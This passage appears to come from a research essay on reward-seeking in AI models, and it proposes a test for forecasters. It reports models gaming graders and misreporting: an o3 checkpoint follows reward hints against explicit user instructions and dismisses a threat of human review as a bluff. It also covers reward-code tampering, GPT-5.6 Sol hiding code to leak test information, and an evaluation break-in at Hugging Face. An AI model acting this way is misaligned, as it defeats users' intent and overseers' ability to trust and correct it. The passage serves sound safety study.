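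A co-author of the study replied that the transcript showed how hard this reasoning can be to classify, and that the study never called metagaming harmful in itself. He said that in clearer cases, the model had an ordinary task but reasoned about monitors or rewards that the task did not mention.

The objection is a good reason not to count every mention of a grader as reward-seeking, since anyone answering a vague question has to guess what the questioner wants. It is weaker against the experiments with synthetic documents, where both copies did the same task and differed only in their beliefs. The critic accepts those results and agrees that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, but doubts that they do so everywhere.

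### When the instruction and the reward conflict

Turner's test requires a direct conflict between the task and the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a very simple example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of their paper. A user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains what looks like a stray block of data indicating that the grader rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint detected the conflict and answered 4.

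*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this test. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released o3, however the instructions were worded. It ignored the hint when the researchers relabelled the reward as a cost or a loss, so it was not following every number in the prompt. As training progressed, the model also increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and still followed it.

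The model may have misunderstood the request and taken the hint as part of its instructions. To test this, the researchers told it with increasing emphasis that they did not want it to follow the hint and that doing so would be misaligned. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, and it also sometimes did so after being told that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat was probably a bluff.

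These cases fit Turner's description better than anything in the coding experiments, but the checkpoints did not behave this way consistently. Højmark and colleagues report that, across a wider set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts. Turner's later predictions set a threshold of 70% and also require tampering or deception, and giving an even number is neither. The checkpoints may also have treated such an artificial puzzle as a game in which the aim was to find the hint.

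A model with a perfect score on this test might want the reward for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification (instrumental reward-seeking). The method of Højmark and colleagues does not distinguish these two motives.

In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term plan would be unlikely to cheat so openly, because it would reveal its misalignment for a trivial gain. The post's author disagreed. He argued that nobody had trained the model to look well behaved at that stage, and that it could reasonably expect that cheating in a toy puzzle would not lead to expensive retraining. He concluded that researchers cannot currently tell which kind of reward-seeker this model is.

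### Tampering and newer models

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an earlier experiment, looked for more drastic behaviour. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed that code only very rarely. This evidence comes from models much weaker than today's, and it concerns tampering, which reward-seeking does not require.

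Developers have since found signs that newer models attend to graders, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity for awareness of grading. In tasks whose prompts did not mention grading, and where the model wrote nothing about it, the monitor still found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Such awareness is weak evidence about motive, since a student can know that an essay will be marked and still write it out of interest.

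Anthropic researchers studying Claude Fable 5 found that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from other environments, and that this distinction grew during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This shows that the representation helped the model earn reward, which a habit with no reference to the grader would not explain. But the model might have used the representation only to work out what each task required, so the fall in reward does not show that it valued reward more than the task.

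The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. Turner would probably call this specification gaming, since the model did not alter the reward itself.

The critic of the metagaming study uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day and reports that it does not cheat in ordinary programming work or in conversations about software design. In July 2026, however, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. To explain both observations, the critic suggests that models pursue reward when a situation looks like a graded exercise and behave differently when it looks like a conversation with a user. When the critic set up a loop that gave a Claude model a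 numerical score to improve, the model raised it in ways that missed the point of the task. The results were much better when the critic gave the model the scoring criteria as guidance, without a score.

These are one person's informal observations, and some other difference between the two settings might be the cause. Another commenter suggested that the cause is how long a model works without human supervision. Researchers could test either explanation by giving a model the same task with and without a visible score, and by varying how often a person checks its work.

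### A version of the test for forecasters

None of these experiments involved forecasting. The models were general-purpose systems, and much of what they had learned about graders came from coding tasks. A forecaster built on one of them could keep the tendency to follow the grader, since training on correctly graded questions does not remove it.

If the critic is right about graded exercises, the tendency would likely appear in forecasting. A question with a closing date, a named source and a requested probability looks very much like an exam question, even after developers have released the forecaster and stopped training it.

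Researchers could test this by adapting the contrastive method. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a past event at 0.7. One copy learns from synthetic documents that its grader uses the absolute difference between the report and the outcome as the loss, while its users want an accurate probability. Under this improper rule, the expected loss is 0.42 for a report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1. A second copy learns that its grader uses the Brier loss, while its users want a plain yes or no, written as 1 or 0.

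| What the forecaster follows | First copy's report | Second copy's report |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 1 | 0.7 |
| Its users | 0.7 | 1 |
| Its habit of giving its best estimate | 0.7 | 0.7 |

This would be close to Turner's test, because the first copy would have to give up the true report to get the better score. A forecaster that did this on a wide range of questions would be score-seeking, though perhaps only as a means to some other goal.

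The test uses past events, so it would not show whether the forecaster would try to influence depositors. Researchers could test that with the live bank question, using f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p and making sure that both copies knew how depositors respond. One copy would learn that the grader uses the Brier loss and that users want a true forecast. The other would learn that the grader measures regret, which is lowest for a true forecast, and that users want a definite answer. A score-seeker that understood the situation would report 0 or 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.
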